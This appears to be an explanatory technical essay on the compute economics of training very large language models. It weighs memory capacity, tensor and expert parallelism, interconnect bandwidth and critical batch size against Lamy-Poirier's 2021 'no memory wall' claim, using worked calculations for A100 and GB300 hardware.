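# Tensor parallelism, fast interconnects and GPU memory in the cost of training very large language models

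## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts as the model processes trillions of tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, too many for one chip to store during training, and the arithmetic would take one chip decades or centuries. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of accelerators, chips that specialise in multiplying matrices, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Training time and much of the cost depend on how developers divide the work, how much memory each chip has and how fast the links between chips are.

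Lamy-Poirier, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow, examined which limit matters most for models with a trillion or more parameters in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (June 2021). He calculated the shortest possible training time for several ways of dividing the work on clusters of Nvidia A100 GPUs. He found "no evidence for a memory wall" and concluded that, cost aside, the real limit was how long training takes.

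Lamy-Poirier drew three conclusions. He argued that memory capacity does not limit training, since a well-organised run needs only a small fraction of an A100's 80 GB. He also concluded that the shortest training time depends on tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each matrix multiplication, and which needs very fast links. Finally, many small devices may work better than fewer large ones, because a large chip has to divide its limited memory bandwidth among a great many computing cores. He supported the first two conclusions with calculations, but raised the third only as a possibility in the closing discussion. The calculations all assume the same 80 GB chip and dense models, which use every parameter for every token. He expected sparser models to need more memory and more network traffic, and left a detailed analysis for later.

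Two months earlier, *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) had forcefully stated the belief he was answering, warning of a "GPU memory wall". It reported that the largest dense models had grown more than 1,000-fold in three years while the memory of a single GPU had grown five-fold, and that a trillion-parameter model needed 320 A100s just to fit. It proposed moving most of the data from GPU memory to the host computer's memory and solid-state drives.

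The two sides had partly different users in mind. Rajbhandari and colleagues worried a good deal about fine-tuning, a short round of further training that adapts a model to a task. By their count, fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 required 128 older V100 GPUs just to hold the model, although 16 had enough computing power for the job, so memory determined the size of the cluster. Lamy-Poirier's claim is about training from scratch, and he granted that the memory problem may return when fine-tuning on small clusters.

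The phrase "memory wall" also has an older meaning. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), William Wulf and Sally McKee coined it in 1995 to describe processor speed improving much faster than memory speed. Gholami and colleagues use the term for limits on memory capacity, bandwidth and latency, and extend it to the links between chips. Lamy-Poirier rejects only the capacity wall, and his case for small devices depends on a speed gap similar to the one Wulf and McKee described.

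### What a training step computes and stores

Each training step has three stages. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer, using multiplications to turn each token's activations (the intermediate results for that token) into new ones, and then makes a prediction. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute a gradient for every weight, meaning which way and how strongly that weight should move to reduce the error. An optimizer, very often Adam, then updates the weights. The two passes take roughly 6 FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

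Four kinds of data fill GPU memory: the weights, their gradients, the optimizer state (Adam keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square) and the activations, which a GPU normally keeps until the backward pass has used them. Weights, gradients and optimizer state grow with the number of parameters. The number of bytes per parameter depends on which copies one counts. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 20, because common practice keeps 16-bit weights and gradients for the forward and backward passes alongside 32-bit copies for the update. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, use 16, and Lamy-Poirier's figures imply 12. Activations grow with the number of tokens in a microbatch, the part of the batch that passes through the model at one time. With activation checkpointing, a GPU discards most activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs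 them, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

A memory's capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes it can deliver per second. An A100 holds 80 GB in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM, fast memory in the same package as the processor) and reads it at about 2,000 GB/s. Its peak arithmetic speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second (312 TFLOP/s), so it can do about 150 FLOP in the time it takes to load one byte. An operation with a lower arithmetic intensity (fewer FLOP per byte moved) leaves the arithmetic units idle. In Lamy-Poirier's examples, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 341 FLOP per byte and can run at full speed, while plain addition takes one FLOP per six bytes and runs far below full speed. More memory capacity would not speed up either operation.

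An operation needs nearly twice as many FLOP per byte to keep Nvidia's B200 busy as it does to keep the older A100 busy. Between the two chips, peak arithmetic speed grew about seven-fold and HBM bandwidth about four-fold, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Links between accelerators

Data also has to travel between chips, over two classes of link. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join a limited group of accelerators, the scale-up domain, at very high speed. A slower scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins these groups into a cluster. Lamy-Poirier assumed domains of at most 16 A100s, each with 300 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction against 25 GB/s of InfiniBand. He called the limit of 16 a design choice that engineers could lift, and Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has since joined 72 GPUs in one domain. *Mixture-of-Kittens*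 (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives its one-way bandwidth as 900 GB/s inside the domain and 100 GB/s outside it. Scale-up links were 12 times as fast as scale-out links in 2021 and are 9 times as fast here, so the ratio has changed little, while the domain has grown more than four-fold.

Every link also has a latency, a fixed delay before a transfer takes effect. This delay hardly matters for one huge transfer, but it adds up over many small ones.

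### Ways of dividing the work

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix of activations X, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights W. A very small case:

```
X = [1 2]    W = [5 6]    X·W = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]          [43 50]
```

Suppose two GPUs, A and B, share this job. Under data parallelism, each keeps all of W and takes different tokens. GPU A multiplies [1 2] by W and gets [19 22], while GPU B multiplies [3 4] by W and gets [43 50]. (In real training, each GPU takes whole sequences of text.) They exchange nothing during the forward pass, but each finishes the backward pass with its own gradient for W, and they have to add these gradients together before the update. They do this with an all-reduce, which is a type of collective, a communication step that involves a whole group of accelerators.

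Keeping two full copies of W wastes memory. Parameter sharding, used in systems such as ZeRO-3 and FSDP, avoids this by storing only the row [5 6] on GPU A and only [7 8] on GPU B. Just before the multiplication, each GPU fetches the other's row (an all-gather). It then multiplies its own tokens by the complete W and discards the fetched row. The GPUs fetch the rows again in the backward pass, and normally repeat both fetches for every microbatch.

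Tensor parallelism leaves each piece of W where it is. Again GPU A has the row [5 6] and GPU B has [7 8], but now each works on both tokens, using the column of X that matches its row:

```
GPU A: [1]·[5 6] = [ 5  6]    GPU B: [2]·[7 8] = [14 16]
       [3]         [15 18]           [4]         [28 32]

Sum:   [19 22]
       [43 50]
```

Each GPU gets a full-size partial result, and the two must be added together to give the answer. That addition is an all-reduce of activations. The GPUs could also split W by columns. GPU A would then hold 5 and 7, need all of X, and produce the finished left-hand column of the answer, 19 and 43. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) describe splitting by columns in one multiplication and by rows in the next, so that each GPU already holds the part of the first output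 that it needs for the second. Each layer then needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, treat all three methods as choices about the same multiplication: which of its two inputs to split, and whether to reassemble an input before using it. Their framework brings out a difference in timing that explains why tensor parallelism needs fast links. A GPU can fetch the next layer's weights while it is still computing the current layer, because those weights do not depend on the result. The partial sums of tensor parallelism do not exist until the multiplication has finished, so the GPUs mostly have to wait while they exchange them.

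Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. GPU A computes X·W and sends the result to GPU B, which holds the next layer. Little data moves, but GPU B is idle until the first microbatch arrives, and GPU A runs out of work before the end. Narayanan and colleagues show that with *p* stages and *m* microbatches, this idle time (the pipeline bubble) equals (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful computing time, or one eighth for two GPUs and eight microbatches. Developers often combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, which is called 3D parallelism.

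Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model on different GPUs. The experts are sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose GPU A holds expert W and GPU B holds expert V. If the router picks V for the first token, the row [1 2] travels to GPU B and the result travels back. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

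Lamy-Poirier singles out tensor parallelism because it can use more GPUs without a larger batch. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, so training needs fewer steps, but beyond the critical batch size the number of steps no longer falls in proportion. Data parallelism uses more GPUs by giving them more data, so it runs into this limit. Pipeline parallelism needs at least one microbatch per stage to keep every stage busy, so the batch size limits it too. Tensor parallelism instead splits the work on the same tokens among more GPUs. On this reasoning, once the batch reaches the critical size, more tensor parallelism is the main way left to finish training sooner.

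### Time and cost

Two identities tie these pieces together:

```
time = FLOP needed / (accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

cost = accelerators × days × price per accelerator-day
```

Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a run uses for the model's own arithmetic. Bubbles, exposed communication and slow memory all lower it.

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, is a convenient test case. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training on 15.6 trillion tokens required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 16,384 H100 GPUs running at 400 TFLOP/s each, or 41 percent utilization. The time identity gives a training time of 67 days, not counting breakdowns.

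It can also be used in reverse to find how many accelerators are needed to meet a deadline, as Xu and colleagues do for the same model. Finishing in 60 days at 40 percent utilization takes 18,478 H100s, whereas about 102 are enough to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state. This gap suggests that Lamy-Poirier's point about capacity holds for dense models. The gap is smaller for MoE models, because every expert takes up memory but only the active ones add arithmetic. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 170 GPUs to hold the model and 1,600 to train it in 60 days, a ratio of roughly 10, compared with 180 for Llama.

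Now put the first identity into the second. The number of accelerators cancels:

```
cost = FLOP needed × price per accelerator-day / (peak FLOP per day × utilization)
```

At fixed utilization, twice as many accelerators finish training in half the time for the same money. DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The full 2.788 million GPU-hours came to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on 2,048 H800 GPUs. On 4,096 GPUs at the same utilization, each trillion tokens would have taken under two days, and the total cost would have been the same.

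Utilization rarely stays exactly constant. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same total batch, each data-parallel group processed half as much data per step, and speed per GPU fell from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s. The larger cluster was about 1.86 times as fast but used about 7 percent more GPU-hours per token.

For a given amount of arithmetic on a given chip, an interconnect can change the cost of training only through utilization and the price of the machine. Suppose faster links raise utilization from 40 to 50 percent. The run then needs a fifth fewer accelerator-days, so the links save money if they add less than a quarter to the price of each accelerator. If the links only let twice as many accelerators work at the old utilization, they halve the training time but save no money. So even if Lamy-Poirier is right that tensor parallelism over fast links is the key to faster training,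 it doesn't follow that this makes training cheaper.

*Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2022) gives the same two relations but adds that the total compute may itself depend on the number of GPUs, because a large cluster tends to force a large batch, and a batch near or above the critical size needs more tokens to reach the same quality. Fast links could then save some money indirectly, since tensor parallelism lets a large cluster work on a smaller batch.

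## Calculations: how much data each way of splitting the work must move

As with memory, the link speed an operation needs depends on how its arithmetic intensity compares with a threshold, which is the number of FLOP the chip can do at full speed in the time the link carries one byte. Above the threshold, a transfer that runs in the background adds almost no time, and below it the chip waits for data. If a transfer cannot run in the background, the chip always waits. The overhead, which is the time lost as a share of computing time, is then the threshold divided by the operation's intensity.

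Lamy-Poirier worked out the thresholds for every route by which data reaches an A100. They are 143 FLOP per byte for the chip's own HBM, 484 for NVLink and about 5,800 for InfiniBand. A fast solid-state drive, the kind of storage that Rajbhandari and colleagues wanted to use, has a threshold of 90,800. (These figures are about 7 percent too low, because they mix decimal and binary gigabytes. In his 2022 paper, Lamy-Poirier gives 520 for NVLink and 6,240 for InfiniBand.)

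### Thin slices and memory bandwidth

Tensor parallelism cuts matrices into slices, and thin slices have a low arithmetic intensity even before any data leaves the chip. Suppose a GPU multiplies an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix of 16-bit numbers. It does 2*mkn* FLOP. It also reads both inputs and writes the output, which comes to 2(*mk* + *kn* + *mn*) bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

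```
intensity = 1 / (1/m + 1/k + 1/n)
```

For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices this is 341, as in Lamy-Poirier's example. The result is always smaller than the shortest of the three sides, so one short side can leave the arithmetic units waiting for data, however long the other two are.

Lamy-Poirier's main example is a dense model with 1.26 trillion parameters, layers 25,600 numbers wide and sequences of 2,560 tokens. Its attention matrices measure 25,600 × 25,600. By the formula above, multiplying one sequence by a whole matrix takes about 2,130 FLOP per byte. Splitting the matrix among 16 GPUs lowers this to about 950, and splitting it among 72 lowers it to about 310. An A100 needs only about 150 to keep memory from limiting its speed, so slicing 16 ways was safe in 2021. Nvidia's GB300 needs about 313, so 72 slices would put it at about the limit of its memory bandwidth.

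Mixture-of-experts models reach this limit much sooner, because their matrices are smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion. Its layers are 7,168 wide and its experts have an inner size of only 3,072, according to Fan and colleagues. In their runs each expert handles about 8,192 tokens at a time. Multiplying by an unsliced expert matrix then takes about 1,700 FLOP per byte, by one slice of eight about 350, and by one slice of 16 about 180, well under what a GB300 needs.

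These slice figures are new calculations, and they are optimistic because they assume that every matrix crosses the memory bus only once. A chip whose cache is too small for the job reads some data several times. Fan and colleagues also note, in general terms, that wide tensor parallelism shrinks the multiplications and lowers GPU utilization. *Compression Trinity* (2026) firmly classes pretraining as limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth. That holds for whole matrices, but the margin shrinks each time they are split further, and it has shrunk with newer chips. A smaller chip would escape the memory-bandwidth limit only if it had more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed.

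### What tensor parallelism sends over the links

Lamy-Poirier derived the arithmetic intensity of tensor parallelism by counting the FLOP and the bytes of a single layer. Let *d* be the width of the layer, *n* the ratio of the feed-forward block's inner width to *d* (usually 4), *a* the number of GPUs that share each multiplication, and *T* the number of tokens.

The layer has four attention matrices of *d* × *d* numbers and two feed-forward matrices of *d* × *nd*, which makes (4 + 2*n*)*d*² parameters. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, plus 2 more because activation checkpointing repeats the forward pass. Each of the *a* GPUs does an equal share:

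```
FLOP per GPU = 8 · T · (4 + 2n) · d² / a
```

Repeating the forward pass also adds two all-reduces per layer to the usual four, which makes six. Each all-reduce adds up a tensor of *T* × *d* numbers at 2 bytes each. In the usual ring method, every GPU passes pieces of the tensor to its neighbour until all have the full sum, and so sends 2(*a* − 1)/*a* times the size of the tensor:

```
bytes sent per GPU = 6 · 2(a − 1)/a · 2Td = 24 · T · d · (a − 1) / a
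```

Dividing the two gives the formula in the paper:

```
intensity = (4 + 2n) · d / (3(a − 1))
```

The ratio of traffic to arithmetic does not depend on the number of tokens, so longer sequences or larger batches do not reduce it. Increasing the width *d* does, because the arithmetic grows with the square of *d* and the traffic only with *d*. Adding GPUs raises the ratio, because each one does less arithmetic but sends almost the same number of bytes.

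For the 1.26-trillion-parameter model, with *d* = 25,600, *n* = 4 and *a* = 16, the intensity is 307,200/45, or about 6,800 FLOP per byte. The time 16 GPUs spend waiting for data would therefore be about 7 percent of their computing time over NVLink, which has a threshold of 484, and about 85 percent over InfiniBand, which has a threshold of 5,800. This calculation underlies Lamy-Poirier's view that tensor parallelism should use the fastest links. He found that only models of extreme size, around 25 trillion parameters, have layers wide enough to use it efficiently over InfiniBand with more than 16 GPUs.

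However, the two percentages are too low by a factor of about two. The formula counts the bytes each GPU sends, but the thresholds of 484 and 5,800 use the combined bandwidth of both directions, which for NVLink is 600 GB/s rather than the 300 GB/s available for sending. Lamy-Poirier's 2022 paper counts the bytes in both directions and gets an intensity of 2*d*/*a*, about half the earlier figure. With matching units, the overhead in the example is about 15 percent on NVLink and 183 percent on InfiniBand (a new calculation from the 2021 formula). The 2022 paper also notes that a GPU can do other work during the two all-reduces of the backward pass, which carry a third of the traffic. If that work completely hides the time they take, the overhead falls to about 10 percent on NVLink and 122 percent on InfiniBand. The correction strengthens the case for fast links.

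### The same formula on 2025 hardware

The GB300 is a good test of whether the conclusion still holds. Nvidia lists 360 PFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU. That figure appears to assume sparsity, a feature that skips zeros and does not help with ordinary training matrices. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives 2,500 TFLOP/s without sparsity for the older GB200, and its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* page reports that the GB300 has the same 16-bit speed. Each GB300 GPU has 8 TB/s of HBM bandwidth and can send 900 GB/s over NVLink and 100 GB/s over the scale-out network.

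The next table compares the two chips' thresholds, counting only the sending direction of each link. The figures in it and in the table after it are new calculations from these specifications.

| Route | A100 (FLOP per byte) | GB300 (FLOP per byte) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 153 | 313 | 2.0× |
| NVLink, one way | 1,040 | 2,780 | 2.7× |
| Scale-out network, one way | 12,480 | 25,000 | 2.0× |

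Arithmetic speed grew eight-fold, more than the speed of any route for data, and NVLink's speed grew least. *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (Sul, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap from the A100 to the B200, with arithmetic speed growing 7.2-fold, NVLink 3-fold and the connection between servers 2-fold.

Putting the GB300's thresholds into the tensor-parallel formula, for the same layers 25,600 wide, gives these overheads:

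| GPUs sharing each multiplication | A100, NVLink | GB300, NVLink | GB300, NVLink, switch does the adding | GB300, scale-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 19% | 11% | 171% |
| 16 | 15% | 41% | 22% | 366% |
| 72 | no such group | 193% | 98% | 1,733% |

The fourth column reflects a change in how GPUs do an all-reduce. Since the H100 generation, Nvidia's NVLink switches have been able to add up the partial results themselves, as Sul and colleagues describe. Each GPU then sends its tensor once and receives the finished sum once, so the traffic falls by almost half compared with the ring.

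Even so, a GB300 rack has many more GPUs than one such multiplication can use efficiently. Lamy-Poirier accepted an overhead of at most 25 percent. Within that limit, about 10 GB300s can share a multiplication if they use the ring method, and about 18 if the switch does the adding. For all 72 to share one, the layers would have to be about 100,000 wide, which in Lamy-Poirier's family of models means a dense model of roughly 38 trillion parameters.

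The speed-up also has a ceiling, because as the group grows, computing time per GPU shrinks towards zero while the bytes each GPU sends hardly change. For this model, GB300s sharing each multiplication by the ring method could be at most about 37 times as fast as one GPU, however many were used, and 72 of them would be about 25 times as fast. For A100s all connected by NVLink, the ceiling would be about 98 times. NVLink groups are no longer limited to 16 GPUs, but faster arithmetic has offset much of the benefit for tensor parallelism.

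Many developers now train with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the GB300's speed to 5,000 TFLOP/s. That doubles every overhead in the table unless the activations are also sent as 8-bit numbers. Links also run below their rated speed, which raises the overheads further. The best transfer method that Sul and colleagues tested on a B200 reached 726 of 900 GB/s. However, GPUs rarely compute at their peak speed, which lowers the overheads. A GPU that sustains half its peak takes twice as long over the arithmetic, so the same traffic adds half the percentage overhead. Omitting activation checkpointing would raise the intensity by about an eighth.

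### Latency and bandwidth

Counting bytes ignores the fixed delays in every transfer. Xu and colleagues include them with a standard approximation, the latency-bandwidth or α–β model:

```
time ≈ r · α + D / B
```

Here *r* is the number of rounds that must run in sequence, α is the fixed delay per round, *D* is the number of bytes each GPU sends, and *B* is the bandwidth it actually gets.

Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose layers are 16,384 wide. For 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes a number, the activations of one layer are 268 MB. In a ring all-reduce across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times that, or 470 MB. Each GPU must send 235 GB/s to finish in 2 ms, or 470 GB/s to finish in 1 ms. Both rates are far above the 100 GB/s that a GB300 can send over the scale-out network.

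A budget of 1 to 2 ms per all-reduce makes sense given how long a layer takes to compute. One layer's forward pass over 8,192 tokens takes about 53 trillion FLOP, or about 16 ms on eight H100s at the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta reported for each. Spending 1 to 2 ms on each of the layer's two all-reduces would add about 12 to 24 percent to that time.

The latency term matters little in this example. A ring of eight GPUs needs 14 rounds. At an assumed delay of 5 microseconds per round, they add 0.07 ms to the 0.52 ms needed to send the bytes at 900 GB/s. In a ring of 72 GPUs, sending the bytes takes 0.59 ms, but the delays from 142 rounds add another 0.71 ms. Having the switch do the adding removes nearly all of these rounds, which saves more time as the group grows.

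Latency matters more than bandwidth when a trained model generates text one token at a time. Xu and colleagues calculate that one token's activations take up only 33 KB, and that a fast service has about 4 to 10 microseconds for each all-reduce. Sending the bytes takes less than a tenth of a microsecond at NVLink speed, so fixed delays take up almost all of that time. Lamy-Poirier called for links with "high bandwidth, low latency", but bandwidth was the more pressing need for training, at least in groups of the size he studied.

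### Moving weights instead of activations

Lamy-Poirier also derived the intensity of data parallelism with parameter sharding. In the forward pass, a GPU fetches each 16-bit weight and passes on a similar amount of data to the others, about 4 bytes per parameter in all. It does 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the intensity is *T*/2, where *T* is the number of tokens the GPU processes between one fetch and the next. The size of the model cancels out, as the number of tokens did for tensor parallelism.

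To reach the InfiniBand threshold of 5,800, a GPU or tensor-parallel group needs about 11,600 tokens per fetch, which takes five sequences of 2,560 tokens. Lamy-Poirier's fastest setup without pipeline parallelism gives five sequences to each group of 16 GPUs. On a GB300, the same reasoning gives a requirement of about 25,000 tokens if the weights come over the scale-out network, but about 2,800 if they come over NVLink (a new calculation), which is less than one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Fast links can thus also keep the communication overhead of parameter sharding low, without any tensor parallelism.

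Pipeline parallelism moves far less data than either method. With the 1.26-trillion-parameter model cut into five stages of consecutive layers, Lamy-Poirier's formula gives about 4.9 million FLOP per byte sent between stages. Even his variant, which assigns the layers in rotation and sends data after each one, reaches about 154,000 FLOP per byte, some 26 times the InfiniBand threshold.

Fan and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, combined the traffic of activations and weights in one formula. Suppose a feed-forward block has two weight matrices, one of *d* × *h′* and one of *h′* × *d*. A microbatch of *S* tokens runs on *t* × *c* GPUs: *t* of them split each matrix (tensor parallelism), and *c* groups take different tokens. The numbers each GPU exchanges per step are

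```
volume = γW · (4dh'/t) · (1 − 1/c)  +  γX · (4Sd/c) · (1 − 1/t)
```

The left-hand term is weight traffic, which shrinks as *t* grows because each GPU works with a smaller slice of the weights. The right-hand term is activation traffic. With a fixed number of GPUs, a larger *t* means a smaller *c*, so each GPU handles activations for more tokens and this term grows.

γW and γX are both 1 when GPUs keep full copies of their slices. The weight traffic is then one all-reduce of the gradients per step. Parameter sharding replaces this with two fetches of the weights and one reduction of the gradients, which moves 1.5 times as much data, so γW = 1.5. Also splitting the activations between the GPUs to save memory adds one all-gather and raises γX to 1.25.

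Now let *s* = *S*/(*tc*) be the number of tokens per GPU, and let *B*t and *B*c be the bandwidths for activations and for weights. For large groups, the time spent on weights is proportional to 6*h′*/(*t* · *B*c) and the time spent on activations to 5*st*/*B*t. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best degree of tensor parallelism:

```
t* = sqrt( 1.2 · (h'/s) · (Bt/Bc) )
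```

Wide feed-forward blocks, few tokens per GPU, and fast links within the tensor-parallel group all favour tensor parallelism. Many tokens per GPU favour moving the weights.

The table below applies the formula to the 2021 model in its setup without pipeline parallelism, and to one expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as Fan and colleagues ran it. All results are new calculations. The two rows of transfer times use the full volume formula with 16-bit numbers and leave out the term 1/*c*.

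| | Dense model of 2021 on A100s | Expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward size *h′* | 102,400 | 3,072 |
| Tokens per GPU *s* | 800 | 8,192 |
| *B*t/*B*c | 12 (NVLink against InfiniBand) | 1 (both on NVLink) |
| Best degree *t*\* | 43 | 0.7 |
| Transfer time with no tensor parallelism | 1,260 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Transfer time with 16-way tensor parallelism | 89 ms | 9.8 ms |

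For the dense model, the best degree of tensor parallelism is well above the 16 GPUs that Lamy-Poirier allowed in one NVLink group, so the group should be as wide as the links permit. A 16-way split cuts the transfer time by a factor of 14 compared with no tensor parallelism. For the DeepSeek expert, the best degree is below 1, which means using no tensor parallelism, and a 16-way split would multiply the transfer time by more than 30.

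Most of the difference comes from the expert's feed-forward size, which is 33 times smaller, and the number of tokens each GPU handles, which is ten times larger, rather than from the links. The number of tokens per GPU is partly a choice. Lamy-Poirier wanted the shortest possible training time, so he spread a batch of limited size over as many GPUs as he could, leaving each with only 800 tokens. Developers who can accept a longer run can give each GPU more. If they instead sought the shortest time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tensor parallelism would start to help again. With all traffic on NVLink, splitting each expert between two GPUs cuts the transfer time once a GPU has fewer than about 1,840 tokens, less than half of one sequence. The 2026 formula is therefore compatible with the 2021 claim, but narrows it to runs that spread a batch very thinly and to models with wide layers.

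The result is also less clear-cut if the weights must cross the scale-out network. Fan and colleagues store each expert's weights in pieces across four NVLink domains, which makes *B*t/*B*c equal to 9 and raises *t*\* to about 2. They still use no tensor parallelism for this model, because of a factor the formula omits.

### Hiding the transfers

The formula for *t*\* assumes that a GPU does no computing during a transfer. But as the two-GPU example showed, a GPU can fetch weights in advance, though not activations. To overlap an activation transfer with computation, software has to split the multiplication into smaller ones and send the results of one while computing the next, and smaller multiplications have a lower arithmetic intensity.

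Fan and colleagues estimate how much of a weight transfer one multiplication can hide. They divide the time for the multiplication by the time for the fetch:

```
ratio = 2 · s · B / (b · (1 − 1/r) · F)
```

In this formula, *s* is the number of tokens that the weight matrix processes, *B* is the bandwidth of the link, *b* is the bytes per weight, *r* is the number of GPUs that share the stored matrix, and *F* is the speed of the multiplication. A ratio above 1 means that the computation takes longer than the fetch, so the fetch can finish while the computation runs.

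For DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 8-bit weights, at the GB300's peak 8-bit speed, the ratio of multiplication time to fetch time is about 3 for weights shared by 64 GPUs over NVLink and about 0.4 for expert weights shared by four GPUs over the scale-out network (new calculations). Fetches within the rack can therefore easily finish during a multiplication. Fetches between racks take longer than a single multiplication at that speed, so Fan and colleagues start them a whole block of layers ahead, which requires keeping more weights in memory. The ratio grows with the number of tokens per expert, which is another reason to keep a lot of work on each GPU.

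Hidden transfers can still slow the computation, since they read from and write to the same HBM. *DWDP* (2026), which studies running trained models on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, calculates that NVLink traffic at full rate takes up 22.5 percent of a Blackwell GPU's memory bandwidth. It reports that the memory-limited part of the work took about 18 percent longer with such traffic in the background. Large matrix multiplications should slow down less because they have memory bandwidth to spare, which thin slices would lack.

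### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models still need fast links to send activations to the chosen experts and back. Xu and colleagues calculate this traffic for DeepSeek-V3, which uses eight experts per token. If one GPU has 512 tokens and all the chosen experts are on other GPUs, it sends 59 MB and receives about the same amount. Sending and receiving this data in 0.5 to 1 ms takes 117 to 235 GB/s per GPU, about half of what tensor parallelism needed in the Llama example.

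In the forward pass through an expert with two matrices, each token takes 4*dh′* FLOP, and sending it there and back moves 4*d* bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore *h′* FLOP per byte, which is 3,072 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a GB300, whose NVLink threshold is 2,780 FLOP per byte, sending the tokens takes about 90 percent as long as the experts' arithmetic at peak speed. Over the scale-out network, it would take about eight times as long as the arithmetic. This calculation is new and rough, but it agrees with Sul and colleagues, who report that communication can take up nearly half of the time in mixture-of-experts layers.

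A large advantage of expert parallelism over tensor parallelism is that its traffic does not keep growing with the group. Fan and colleagues point out that, with a fixed number of tokens per GPU, tensor parallelism sends an amount of data proportional to *t* − 1, whereas expert parallelism sends each token only to the few experts the router picks, whether the group has eight GPUs or 64. They therefore spread the experts over 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack and keep all of this traffic on NVLink. An NVLink domain too large for tensor parallelism in one dense layer is thus still useful for mixture-of-experts models, but the traffic depends on the router's choices and can be uneven. If the router sends many tokens to the same experts, the GPUs that hold them receive more data and more work than the rest, and the whole group has to wait for the slowest.

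## Calculations: the shortest possible training time and the memory it needs

Shortening a training run requires both low data-transfer overhead and more GPUs working at once, but the batch size limits how many GPUs can work on a single training step. Lamy-Poirier combined this limit with the transfer overhead to estimate the shortest possible training time for a trillion-parameter model, then calculated how much memory the fastest setup would use.

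### The critical batch size

Past the critical size, a larger batch no longer cuts the number of steps in proportion. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes the equation that Sam McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018 to describe this change:

```
(K / K_min − 1) × (D / D_min − 1) = 1
```

Here *K* is the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen loss (its prediction error), and *D* is the number of tokens it processes on the way. *K*min and *D*min are the lowest possible values of each. Since *D* is *K* times the batch size *B*, the equation splits into two, with the critical batch size *B*crit defined as *D*min/*K*min:

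```
steps:   K = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)
tokens:  D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)
```

A batch one tenth of the critical size uses only 10 percent more tokens than the minimum but takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. At the critical size, steps and tokens are both twice their minimum. A batch ten times the critical size takes only 10 percent more steps than the minimum but uses 11 times as many tokens.

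To find the critical size without a long series of runs, researchers often estimate it from the noise in the gradients. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the full formula:

```
B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (Gᵀ H G)
```

*G* is the true gradient, Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples scatter around it, and *H* is the curvature of the loss. The useful batch size grows as this scatter increases relative to the gradient. A common shortcut leaves out *H*, which takes a lot of computation. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, this shortcut can give values orders of magnitude below the critical batch size measured directly.

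The estimate in the 2021 paper rests on a scaling result that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They found that the critical batch, in tokens, grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Lamy-Poirier still needed one known value to fix the scale, and assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 exactly at its critical size, with 3.2 million tokens per batch:

```
critical batch (tokens) ≈ 573 × (parameters)^(1/3)
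```

For Lamy-Poirier's 1.26-trillion-parameter model, this gives a critical batch of about 6.2 million tokens, or 2,420 sequences of 2,560 tokens. A year later, he took a different value for GPT-3 from the 2020 work, about 10 million tokens. With that value, the larger model's critical batch would be about 19 million tokens, so the 2021 figure was uncertain by a factor of three.

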